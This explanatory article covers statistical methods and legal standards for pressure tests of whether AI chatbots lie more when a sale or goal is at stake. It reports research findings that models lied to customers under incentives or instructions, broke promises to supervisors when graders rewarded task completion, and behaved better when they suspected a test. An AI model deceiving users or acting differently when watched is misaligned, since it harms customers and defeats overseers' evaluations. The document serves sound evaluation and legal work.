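# Statistical standards and selective testing in litigation over whether AI falsehoods respond to pressure

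## What a pressure test of AI honesty measures, and the statistics needed to read it

Chatbots and other AI systems built on large language models sometimes make false statements. Often this is because the model has learned a fact badly, or because it produces a plausible answer where it has no good one, which people in the field call hallucination. But a model can also misstate a fact that it gets right in other circumstances, and do so more often when the falsehood would serve a goal set by its instructions or training, such as closing a sale. An incentive-variation test, or pressure test, is meant to distinguish these two cases. Testers give the system the same tasks with and without a reason to mislead, change nothing else, and measure whether it makes false statements more often when it has that reason.

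A lawsuit can depend on the result of a pressure test. Suppose a customer buys a phone because the retailer's chatbot falsely said the warranty covered water damage. The customer's lawyers would want to show that the chatbot tells more falsehoods when a sale is at stake, and therefore that the system, as the retailer set it up, misleads in the retailer's favour. The retailer would want to show that the chatbot makes about as many mistakes when nothing is at stake, which would make the warranty answer an ordinary error.

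The difference matters because US law treats the two kinds of falsehood differently. Fraud generally requires that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth, while negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care. Nobody can sue a chatbot, so the state of mind at issue is the company's, but the pattern of the chatbot's errors is relevant to it. If the falsehoods cluster where the sales instructions reward them, the company will find it harder to call them accidents, especially if its own engineers had already seen the pattern. An even spread of errors is consistent with imperfect technology, for which the company may still owe damages under a different legal theory.

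### The procedure, step by step

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a well-documented public version of the procedure. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to compare models. This one has over 1,500 items. Its developers published 1,000 and held back the rest to catch models that had merely adapted to the public ones.

Each item starts from a fact that someone can check, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%. To find out what the model answers when it has no reason to mislead, the testers first ask about the fact directly three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions whose answers should agree with the direct one. If the answers conflict, the testers record that the model has "no belief" on the point and do not count anything it later says about it as a lie. Whether a language model believes things in the way a person does is disputed,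 and Ren and colleagues avoid the question by defining a belief, for their purposes, as a consistent answer given without pressure.

The test then puts the model under pressure. Human writers composed prompts in which an honest answer would interfere with another task the model had been given, such as drafting a press statement or a grant proposal. They avoided prompts that offered "new evidence" for the false claim, since a model might reasonably change its mind in response. In one of the six categories, which resembles the phone retailer's case, the operator's instructions privately give the model the true facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. This category needs no belief questions because the instructions already supply the facts.

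A second language model extracts the value, if any, that each answer commits to. An answer that only reports what "some people say" counts as no commitment. A simple program then compares the value the tested model gave under pressure with the one it gave when asked neutrally. The item counts as a lie if the two differ and as honest if they match. Items where the tested model evaded the question or had no belief are counted separately.

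The treatment of intent and the grader's error rate would both come up quickly in cross-examination. Ren and colleagues define lying to include an intent that the listener accept the statement as true, but they build that intent into the scenarios and do not check for it in each item. They measure a contradiction between two answers. On 150 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, the automatic result matched theirs 86.4% of the time, so the two disagreed on roughly one item in seven. Grading errors mostly blur a real difference if they fall equally on neutral and pressured answers, but they can create a difference where none exists if they fall more heavily on pressured answers.

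MASK also never runs the pressured task with the pressure removed, a comparison that a litigant would want. It compares the pressured task only with bare factual questions. A model might answer a bare question correctly and still get the fact wrong while writing a press release, even with no incentive to mislead. An incentive-variation test therefore needs, among other controls, a neutral condition that gives the model the same task without the reason to mislead.

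### What the benchmark found, and where models stand now

In the 2025 results, most models often contradicted themselves. Of the 32 models in the full table, 29 lied on between 20 and 60% of the items. Grok 2 had the highest rate, 63.0%, while GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of items and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest rate, 13.1%, but it is hard to credit that to honesty. It is a very small model that got only 23.0% of the facts right when asked neutrally, and a model with few stable beliefs has few to contradict, which lowers its measured lying rate.

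An expert who told a jury that GPT-4o "lies 44.5% of the time" would be badly wrong, because Ren and colleagues kept only prompts that had already produced a deceptive response. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page on which the data company Scale AI ranks models on the benchmark's private items, reports that the writers worked adversarially against seven named models and that about 65% of their prompts survived filtering. The rates allow a comparison between models on hard cases and show that such contradictions happen, but they don't measure how often customers encounter them.

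The rates also depend on how many times each prompt is run, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any of the ten answers was one, GPT-4o's rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%, with the same models and prompts.

Newer models score much higher. Scale Labs reports the share of private items on which a model doesn't lie, and the listed scores range from about 42% to about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, scored 95.3% with its reasoning mode on, against 60.1% for a late-2024 version of GPT-4o. These scores count evasive answers and missing beliefs, which make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses, as not lying.

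Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a pre-release test report published in September, records that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the company's other recent models on 904 public MASK items. The drop came from cases in which the operator's instructions steered the model into writing false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model identified the claim as false in its written reasoning but produced it anyway, partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

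A plaintiff could call that lying, since the model had the correct information and wrote the opposite. A defendant could answer that the model was playing an assigned role. At least one developer has adopted the defendant's view in its scoring. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90% for Grok 4.6, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5, on a modified version of MASK that does not count obvious role-play as lying. (The company corrected its MASK result five days after first publishing the card.) An earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which points out that xAI's own risk framework had set the limit at 50%. The fall from 71.9% to 1.90% can't be attributed to the models alone, because the scoring rule also changed. A court that hears a "MASK score" therefore needs to know which version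 of the test produced it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, testers give a customer-service chatbot 200 scenarios. Each scenario is one task with one fact at stake, such as whether a warranty covers water damage. The testers use only facts that the chatbot states correctly when asked directly. They run each scenario once in the neutral condition and once in the pressure condition, where the chatbot's instructions add a reason to mislead, such as a sales target. The two results for a scenario form a matched pair.

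| | False under pressure | True under pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False in the neutral condition** | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| **True in the neutral condition** | 24 | 160 | 184 |
| **Total** | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The falsehood rate, the share of answers that state something false, is 8% in the neutral condition and 17% under pressure, a rise of 9 percentage points. The chatbot knows all 200 facts but sometimes garbles one in a longer exchange, so it states 16 falsehoods even in the neutral condition. MASK does not supply this baseline.

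### The statistical terms

To judge whether a rise like this could be due to luck, statisticians first assume that the pressure makes no difference and that the two columns differ only because the chatbot's answers vary from run to run. This assumption is called the **null hypothesis**. They then work out how surprising the data would be if it were true.

In 170 of the 200 scenarios the chatbot made a true statement both times or a false one both times, so those scenarios give no sign of an effect in either direction. The other 30 changed, 24 of them towards falsehood under pressure and 6 towards truth. If the pressure made no difference, each of the 30 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin toss. Thirty fair tosses split 24 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, with a probability of about 0.0014, or once in 700 tries. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's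 test, and its result is a **p-value**, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true.

A result has **statistical significance** when its p-value falls below a threshold the researcher chose beforehand, usually 0.05 by convention. The p-value in the example is well below 0.05. "Significant" is a technical term here and does not mean important.

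A **confidence interval** gives a range for the size of the change. In the example, the usual 95% interval for matched pairs runs from about 3.8 to about 14.2 percentage points. The 95% means that if many teams repeated the test on fresh scenarios and each computed its own interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true change. The range is wide, and each side will probably quote the end that favors it. The interval covers only scenarios of the kind the testers drew from. If one party's expert wrote all 200, it describes the uncertainty about scenarios that this expert would write, and the customer's actual conversation may have been rather different.

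**Power** is the probability that a test will reach significance when a real change of a given size exists. If the chatbot's true tendencies are exactly those in the table, a test with 200 scenarios would detect the change close to nine times in ten, while a test with 50 would detect it less than one time in four. With 50 scenarios, a typical result might be 6 that turn false under pressure and 1 that goes the other way, which gives a p-value of 0.125. So a company whose expert ran 50 scenarios and reported "no significant difference" would have shown very little, because the test would probably have missed a change of this size.

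A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be read as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though this is the most common misreading. The 0.0014 above does not mean that there is a 0.14% chance that the chatbot is insensitive to pressure, or a 99.86% chance that it misleads for gain. Those chances depend on how plausible the claim was before the test. If 100 of 1,000 chatbots respond to pressure, a test with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05 would flag 80 of those 100, along with about 45 of the 900 that don't respond. More than a third of the flagged chatbots, 45 out of 125, would then be false alarms, although every one of them had a p-value below 0.05.

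A small p-value also doesn't show that a change is large. With 20,000 scenarios instead of 200, a rise of less than one percentage point could produce the same 0.0014, and a real rise of that size may or may not matter legally. The p-value doesn't identify a cause either. If the pressure prompt was also longer or more confusing than the neutral one, the p-value can't show whether pressure, length or confusion caused the rise.

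### Admissibility, weight and the standard of proof

In a US federal court, such a test raises questions of admissibility, which is whether the judge lets the jury hear the evidence, and weight, which is how much the evidence should count once admitted.

Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for federal judges, take the view that a statistical study designed to address a material issue will generally be admissible. Most statistical methods that experts use in court come from textbooks and journals, so they generally satisfy important parts of the test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision that requires scientific testimony to rest on scientific knowledge. The matched-pairs comparison above is a textbook method.

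A judge can still exclude the study if it is so poorly executed that it fails Federal Rules of Evidence 403 and 702, or if it suits the problem so badly that it lacks what *Daubert* called "fit". Poor fit looks like the more serious danger for pressure tests. A MASK score based on moon-landing claims has little to do with a retailer's warranty answers, and a test of this year's model may have little to do with the version the customer used. Kaye and Stern also cite *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), in which the Supreme Court suggested that trial judges hold experts to the rigour of their ordinary professional work. By that standard, an AI researcher who would never publish a result from a single prompt wording should have trouble presenting one in court.

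Kaye and Stern observe that disputes over statistical evidence are more often about how much weight it deserves or whether it is enough to prove the claim. The jury then hears about the 9-point rise along with the rest of the evidence, including the sales instructions, the chat logs and the engineers' messages to each other.

The usual standard of proof in a civil case is the preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim must be more likely true than not. Some claims, including fraud in many states, require "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard. A p-value can't be converted into either standard, because a p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. As the example of the 1,000 chatbots shows, a standard of proof concerns how probable the claim is given all the evidence, while a p-value concerns how probable the data are if the claim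 is false. Confusing the two can hurt either party. A pressure test with a p-value of 0.20 may still help prove a case in which the chatbot was instructed to close the sale at any cost, and one with a p-value of 0.001 may fail to prove a case if the jury concludes that the scenarios were nothing like the customer's conversation.

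## The comparison that isolates the incentive

The warranty chatbot's 9-point rise in falsehoods is unlikely to be due to chance. But the model received the sales target as extra text, which can change a language model's answers for reasons unrelated to the sale.

Suppose the added paragraph reads: "You are our star salesman. This branch has to sell forty phones by tonight or it closes, so do whatever it takes." The extra length may distract the model from the warranty terms. "Whatever it takes" comes close to an order to lie. "Star salesman" gives the model a character, and it may just be writing what pushy salesmen say in the books and scripts it learned from. Few real branches depend on one evening's phone sales, so the model may infer that somebody is testing it and answer accordingly. A plaintiff who argues that the chatbot misled customers because a sale was at stake has to address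 all four explanations.

### Controls for the added text

Distraction is the easiest confound to control. In the neutral condition, the testers replace the paragraph about the sales target with an equally long one that has no stakes, such as a description of the branch's opening hours or new carpets. If that paragraph raises the falsehood rate as much as the sales target does, the chatbot is easily distracted and the test provides no evidence that it responds to the incentive.

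*Lying to Win* (2026), which had three models play the same game under different instructions, offers indirect evidence that extra text alone does little. None of the models deceived when the instructions mentioned no threat, and adding a definition of losing raised the deception rate to 1.28% at most. A threat of shutdown raised it to 26.72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42.00% for Qwen 3 235B, while GPT-4o stayed at zero.

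Testers can also apply pressure towards the truth by keeping the stakes but attaching them to accuracy, so that the branch closes if one more customer gets wrong information about a warranty. A model that garbles facts whenever the instructions sound urgent will do badly here too, but one that responds to the incentive should do at least as well as in the neutral condition.

The most informative control reverses the incentive. The testers keep the character, the urgency, the length and almost all the wording of the paragraph, but change which answer makes money for the branch. They could tell the chatbot that the branch loses money on every phone returned after a warranty dispute, so a false promise of cover no longer brings a gain. If the chatbot still promises cover that doesn't exist, the gain can't be the reason.

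Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI ran a reversal of this kind by changing what the model believed. According to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the opposite. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file, although it could not finish the task without editing it. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise in 87% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its behaviour followed the grader even against the leaders' wishes. Few plaintiffs could repeat this, since they would need permission to retrain the model.

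An implied order to lie is harder to separate from an incentive, because reversing the incentive also reverses the implied order. Testers can remove the directive words and state only consequences ("the branch closes if it misses its target"). They can also add a condition that openly tells the model to lie, to measure the effect of an order alone. How much this matters in court depends on who wrote the paragraph containing the incentive. If the retailer's instructions said "do whatever it takes", the plaintiff hardly needs to separate order from incentive, since the retailer supplied both. If the plaintiff's expert wrote those words for the test, the retailer can argue that the expert told the chatbot to lie.

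### Falsehoods that serve the incentive and falsehoods that don't

An incentive to sell should produce errors that help the sale, while a general loss of accuracy should produce errors whether or not they help. Testers can therefore include scenarios in which a false answer would lose the sale, such as telling a customer that a warranty excludes cracked screens when it covers them. In the hypothetical results below, two chatbots show the same 9-point rise in falsehoods that help the sale.

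| | Neutral condition | Pressure condition | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot A:** false answer helps the sale | 8% | 17% | 9 points |
| **Chatbot A:** false answer hurts the sale | 8% | 9% | 1 point |
| **Chatbot B:** false answer helps the sale | 8% | 17% | 9 points |
| **Chatbot B:** false answer hurts the sale | 8% | 16% | 8 points |

A sales target makes Chatbot B less accurate about warranties in general, but it makes Chatbot A less accurate almost only where a mistake earns money. The key measure is the rise in falsehoods that serve the incentive minus the rise in those that don't, which is 8 points for A and 1 point for B. An expert who reported only the 9-point rise that both chatbots show would make them look identical.

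The subtraction removes the effect of distraction, which should make both kinds of answer worse. It doesn't remove the effect of role-play or an implied order, since a model playing a pushy salesman would also err only in favor of the sale. To rule out role-play, the testers still need to reverse the incentive while keeping the character the same.

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests seven models on software-development tasks, shows a selective rise in real data. The rate of what it calls active deception was 49.88% in the neutral condition, 55.60% with a reward and 68.45% under pressure. The rate of passive deception, which it counts separately, hardly changed (64.29%, 62.62% and 65.24%). A general loss of accuracy would probably have raised both rates. But this comparison is looser than the one in the table, because passive deception isn't the same as a falsehood that works against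 the incentive.

### KnownLieBench: the same customers, with and without a motive

A test published in August 2026 is much closer to the phone retailer's case than MASK is. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, by researchers at Notre Dame and three other American universities, introduces KnownLieBench, in which a model handles customer-service chats in eight domains, including refunds, security deposits, vehicle recalls and debt collection. Each of its 112 cases combines a written rule with one customer's record. The customer is entitled to what they ask for in 64 cases, and a refusal is correct in the other 48, so the testers can check whether the model and the grader can tell a justified refusal from a false one.

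Before each chat, the model reads the rule and the record and answers a factual question about what the customer is owed, with no customer present and nothing at stake. The chat then runs in one of three versions. In the honest control, the model receives instructions to follow the policy. In the incentive-only version, it receives a private note that describes the company's interest in withholding the remedy but doesn't mention lying. In the instructed version, it receives an order to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. The main results count only cases in which the customer was owed something and the model answered the factual question correctly.

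The researchers ran all three versions on 18 models. The table covers five of them and gives the share of counted cases in which each made a false claim, averaged over simulated customers with high, medium and low trust in the agent.

| | Honest control | Incentive only | Instructed to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| **MiniMax-M2.7** | 1.0% | 3.6% | 83.3% |
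| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 2.1% | 53.1% | 86.4% |

Across all 18 models, the lying rate was about 24 to 25% with the incentive alone and about 69% when the models were told to lie. MiniMax-M2.7 shows why the two conditions should be reported separately. It lied readily when told to but seldom otherwise, so a plaintiff who showed only that a chatbot lies on command would have shown almost nothing about whether it lies to make a sale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in about half the cases without being told to lie, even though it had identified the correct entitlement minutes earlier.

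The retailer's expert would start with the wording of the prompts. In the refund domain, the honest control is a ten-word note asking the model to resolve the request "accurately and per policy". The incentive note has 73 words. It is marked private, calls a cash refund on a closing account a serious failure, and gives the model the objective of avoiding the refund "by any means available to you". The two versions differ in length, secrecy, how close they come to an order, and whether they mention accuracy, and there is no reversed version. Length alone is unlikely to have taken DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 2% to 53%, but we can't determine from this design how much of the jump came from "by any means".

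The knowledge check also covers only the entitlement, so a model that invents a fee or a deadline may not have known the truth about it. For the 15 models with stored transcripts, the researchers recalculated the incentive-only rate using only lies from chats in which the agent never mentioned the remedy the customer was owed, and the rate fell from 21.9% to 14.7%. A plaintiff's expert should therefore check whether the chatbot knew the exact fact it misstated to the customer.

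### False answers without a deceptive mechanism

Sometimes an answer looks like a lie even though the supposed cause is absent. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Anyone can download and inspect these models, so researchers can measure how much probability each one assigns to the true and the false answer before it picks one.

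The first experiment was a guessing game. The model saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which it had chosen, it gave answers spread across all ten, and its answer could change when the question was repeated. There was no secret choice, because the text before the question was identical in every run and did not specify one. A tester who took the first reply as the secret would have wrongly recorded different later replies as lies. When the instructions did supply a secret choice, the model gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability. This is one more reason to test only facts that the model can be shown to have.

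In the second experiment, the model read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it. Language models usually pick their words partly at random. When that random pick could land on the false answer, it did so about one time in five, even though the model mostly rated the true answer as more likely. Shkolnikov then had a random selector outside the model choose between the two answers, and it returned the false one about 53% of the time with no motive involved. A single transcript of a false warranty answer is therefore very weak evidence of a motive.

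The third experiment reused a well-known scenario in which a trading program called Alpha buys shares on an insider tip and then reports to its manager, Amy. Shkolnikov varied whether Amy already knew about the tip, while the report had no effect on the money. When she didn't know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. This counts against the idea that such answers are always noise, since the models responded to whether a lie could work. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the form of the question. For Gemma, the gap was 59 points when the truthful answer was "yes" and 8 points when it was "no".

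The phone retailer has the same problem. A customer asks whether the warranty covers water damage, and the false answer that helps the sale is also the agreeable one, "yes". If every scenario has that form, the test can't distinguish a chatbot that lies for sales from one that says "yes" more often when its instructions are upbeat. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) also asked each question in a logically reversed form and combined the two results, so that a lean towards "yes" or "no" cancels out. Shkolnikov disputes their wider conclusion that lopsided errors reveal a hidden goal, because uneven ability could also produce them, but the reversed questions are still a good control.

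Shkolnikov also reversed the payoff. Under one rule Alpha's position lost its gains if the report named the insider source, and under the other it lost them if the report did not. Some runs added a sentence that gave Alpha the objective of maximising returns. If the models were pursuing that objective, the sentence should have increased concealment when concealment paid and reduced it when concealment cost money. Instead it increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points respectively for Gemma and by 9 and 4 for Qwen. At least part of the effect therefore seems to come from the models playing the character of a profit-seeker, whether or not concealment was profitable.

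Shkolnikov treats that result as exploratory because the models' answers about the payoff rules fell below the standard set for them. Each run included check questions, such as whether naming the source would mean losing the position's gains. A model can't respond to a reversed incentive if it has misread the rule, so an expert who reports that a chatbot ignored one should first show that the chatbot could correctly identify which answer the incentive rewarded.

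A further experiment measured how much of the deception came from the prompt itself. Giving Alpha an objective and a reason to conceal had much less effect than also suggesting that it describe the trade as the result of public analysis. The sentence suggesting this tactic added about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov settled the analysis rules after data collection had begun, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but gaps this large should concern anyone who writes pressure prompts, because a prompt that suggests what to say mainly measures obedience.

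### Errors by the grader, and blinding

The grader in a large test is usually another language model. Its **sensitivity** is the share of false answers that it marks as false, and its **specificity** is the share of true answers that it marks as true. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the standard formula, which for falsehoods reads:

graded rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

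A fairly good grader might have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If the warranty chatbot's true rates are 8% in the neutral condition and 17% under pressure, this grader would report 0.90 × 8% + 0.05 × 92% = 11.8% and 0.90 × 17% + 0.05 × 83% = 19.45%. The true 9-point change would show up as about 7.7 points. Whatever the starting rates, such a grader shrinks a change by the same factor, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which is 0.85 here.

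An expert can correct for the shrinkage. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) inverts the formula, using a sample of hand-labelled answers to estimate the grader's error rates. Without such a sample, a low reading may mean little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the fault patterns present. With a sensitivity of 0.2, a 9-point change would appear as at most 1.8 points. Grader error rates that are the same in both conditions therefore tend to favour the retailer.

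Grading errors that differ between the conditions can favour either side, and they arise easily if the grader can see which condition an answer came from. Suppose pressure has no effect and the chatbot's true falsehood rate is 8% in both conditions. The grader sees "sales target" in the instructions, marks more doubtful answers as false, and so wrongly flags 10% of true answers instead of 5%. The reported rate rises from 11.8% to 16.4%, and the 4.6-point effect comes entirely from the grader. Fiedler found an even worse case when comparing two models on biology questions. The grader was much better at judging one model's answers than the other's, and a correction that assumed equal error rates gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. To be safe, testers should have people label answers from each condition separately.

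**Blinding** means hiding the condition from the grader. The grader gets the chatbot's answer and the true fact, in random order and without the instructions that produced the answer. In KnownLieBench, the grading model does not receive the private note, and a false claim counts only if the grader quotes it and a program finds the quotation in the agent's own lines. Blinding can fail if the answer reveals the condition, for example by ending with "buy today and I'll throw in a case." One remedy is to extract the bare claim ("covers water damage: yes") with a separate program and grade only that.

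Even a blinded grader needs checking against people. KnownLieBench compared its grader with human labels on 60 conversations, and they agreed 92.8% of the time. When four other models regraded part of the data, the lying rates moved by 3 to 7 percentage points on average, and by 20 in the worst case. All four still found more lying under instruction than under incentive alone, a difference of more than 40 points. A 9-point effect is small enough that a party could produce or erase it by switching graders halfway through a test.

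### Models that suspect a test

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one rigged task, but in 7% when one added line identified the task as part of a benchmark. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed (57% and 53%). In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found no significant change when they only told agents that they were in an evaluation, but large shifts in opposite directions when they named the evaluation's correct purpose or an incorrect one.

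If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will hide a real response to pressure, which helps the company. The bias can also run the other way, which would help the plaintiff. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some misconduct in tests to models giving researchers what they seem to want. Subtracting one condition's results from the other's removes neither bias, because a threat to close the branch looks much more like a test than an ordinary question about a warranty does. Using the retailer's real instructions and real customer questions, and changing only the sales target, gives the model less reason to suspect a test than a scenario invented by an expert would.

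## How large a change counts as evidence

Both sides can accept the controls in a pressure test and still describe its result very differently. The customer's lawyer will tell the jury that the sales target more than doubled the warranty chatbot's falsehoods, from 8% of scenarios to 17%. The retailer's lawyer will reply that the chatbot told the truth 92% of the time without the target and 83% of the time with it. Both statements are accurate, so the court has to know which measure suits each question.

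### Differences, ratios and odds

The simplest measure is the difference between the two rates, 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 14.2. The ratio of the rates, which epidemiologists call the relative risk, is 17 ÷ 8, or about 2.1, and the usual interval for a ratio from matched pairs is about 1.3 to 3.4. The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. The chatbot gave 34 false answers and 166 true ones under pressure, and 16 false and 184 true in the neutral condition, so the odds ratio is (34 ÷ 166) ÷ (16 ÷ 184), or about 2.4.

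The relationship between these measures depends on the baseline, which is the falsehood rate in the neutral condition. The table compares the warranty chatbot with two others whose falsehood rates rise by the same 2 points.

| | 8% to 17% | 1% to 3% | 50% to 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference** | 9 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| **Ratio of falsehood rates** | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.04 |
| **Ratio of truth rates** | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
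| **Odds ratio** | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.08 |
| **Excess share of falsehoods under pressure** | 53% | 67% | 4% |

If each of the last two chatbots answers 100,000 warranty questions a year, pressure adds 2,000 false answers for each, which is two thirds of the first chatbot's false answers but only 4% of the second's. The difference in rates is therefore useful for estimating how many customers a practice affected, while the ratio is useful for judging whether pressure produced a particular falsehood. If an expert reports the rates with and without pressure, the other side can calculate either measure.

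A ratio also depends on which outcome the expert counts. Kaye and Stern give the example of a school that admits 5% of men and 1% of women. Women's chance of admission is one fifth of men's, but their risk of rejection is only 4% higher. The odds ratio avoids this problem because swapping the outcomes only inverts it, but its meaning is less obvious. Matched pairs add to the confusion because they have their own odds ratio, which compares only the scenarios that changed. Here it is 24 ÷ 6, or 4. An expert could correctly testify that pressure "quadrupled the odds", and most jurors would wrongly conclude that the chatbot told four times as many falsehoods.

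A high baseline can hide a strong response. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told each model that its answer was wrong and asked it to reconsider. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from calling 30.5% of the reviews genuine to 42.5%, a rise of 12 points. GPT-4.1 rose by only 4 points, but it started at 92.5% and had little room left. Its "fake" verdicts fell by more than half, from 7.5% to 3.5%, while Claude's fell by about a sixth. Claude moved further by the difference, and GPT-4.1 moved further by the odds ratio. (A cross-examiner would also notice that Jittham's headline average rise of 12.8 points doesn't match the six individual rises, which average 11.2.)

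Jittham also reports Cohen's *h*, a standardised measure of the gap between two percentages. The warranty chatbot's value would be about 0.28. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed treating 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium in behavioural research, so the retailer's expert could truthfully call the effect "small". That label means little here, because Cohen did not choose those thresholds to judge how often a shop may mislead its customers.

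### What the matched-pairs test adds

The 24 to 6 split that McNemar's test examines can also be expressed in standard errors, the unit courts tend to use. If pressure made no difference, about 15 of the 30 scenarios would have turned false under pressure, with a standard error of √(30 × ½ × ½), or about 2.7. The observed count of 24 is 9 more than expected, or about 3.3 standard errors.

The test's p-value depends on more than the two falsehood rates. Each row below describes a test with 200 scenarios, a neutral rate of 8% and a pressure rate of 17%.

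| False only under pressure | False only in the neutral condition | False in both | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 16 | 0.000008 |
| 24 | 6 | 10 | 0.0014 |
| 34 | 16 | 0 | 0.015 |

In the top row, the chatbot gets 16 scenarios wrong both with and without pressure and another 18 wrong only under pressure, while no scenario changes from wrong to right. In the bottom row, it gets no scenario wrong in both conditions, so much of the change looks like run-to-run noise. An expert who discloses only "8% and 17%" has withheld the counts the other side needs to check the calculation.

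Some analysts treat the two paired conditions as separate samples. Jittham did so, although every condition used the same 200 reviews. For the warranty chatbot, that method would give a change of 2.7 standard errors and a p-value of about 0.007. The evidence looks weaker because the method doesn't account for some scenarios being harder than others.

A plaintiff's expert may also argue that only a rise matters and report the one-sided p-value, about 0.0007. Kaye and Stern think the choice between one-sided and two-sided tests matters little if the expert discloses it and nobody treats 5% as a strict cutoff.

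### Two or three standard deviations

Judges who have never seen a pressure test will probably look for thresholds in areas of law where statistics are familiar. The best known comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered how a Texas county chose its grand jurors. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the population, so about 688 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years would have been Mexican-American if the county had chosen at random. The actual number was 339. In a footnote, the Court calculated a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. It added that, as a general rule for such large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the drawing was random.

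The Court's "standard deviation" is what statisticians call a standard error, and Kaye and Stern equate two and three of them with p-values of about 5% and 0.3%. Courts of appeals have given some weight to the threshold of two. In *Paige v. California*, a dispute over promotions in the California Highway Patrol, the Ninth Circuit found it an error to reject results above 1.96 standard deviations as insignificant, because experts on both sides had accepted that threshold.

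This yardstick suits a pressure test because both calculate the standard deviation in the same way. The Court took the square root of 870 × 0.791 × 0.209, and McNemar's test takes the square root of 30 × 0.5 × 0.5. At 3.3 standard errors, the warranty chatbot's result passes even the stricter version. But like the p-value, the yardstick measures only how poorly chance explains the data, not how large the change is.

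Passing a significance test doesn't establish the plaintiff's explanation. Kaye and Stern describe *Mapes Casino v. Maryland Casualty* (1968), in which a casino claimed on its insurance for thefts by employees. Its craps tables had kept 6% of the money over 18 months when they should have kept 20%. The gap was far too large to be luck, but the court pointed out that cheating by other people could have caused it. A retailer can similarly argue that role-play or confusion raised the falsehood rate.

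A court must also decide what to measure the gap from, which was the dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Black teachers made up 3.7% of a Missouri district's new hires over two years. They made up 5.7% of teachers in the surrounding county, but 15.4% with the city of St. Louis included, whose schools tried to keep a staff that was half Black. The Court said the smaller gap might weaken the government's case and the larger one might strengthen it, and it sent the choice back to the trial court. The warranty test also has two possible baselines. The chatbot stated all 200 facts correctly when asked directly, so a plaintiff who uses direct questions as the baseline can claim a rise of 17 points. The fairer baseline is the same customer-service task without the sales target, which gives a rise of 9 points.

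### The four-fifths rule

In employment law, federal guidelines from 1978 set a threshold for the size of a disparity. Enforcement agencies generally treat a hiring or promotion procedure as having an adverse impact if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Kaye and Stern explain that the rule helps the agencies spot substantially discriminatory practices, which the employer must then usually justify.

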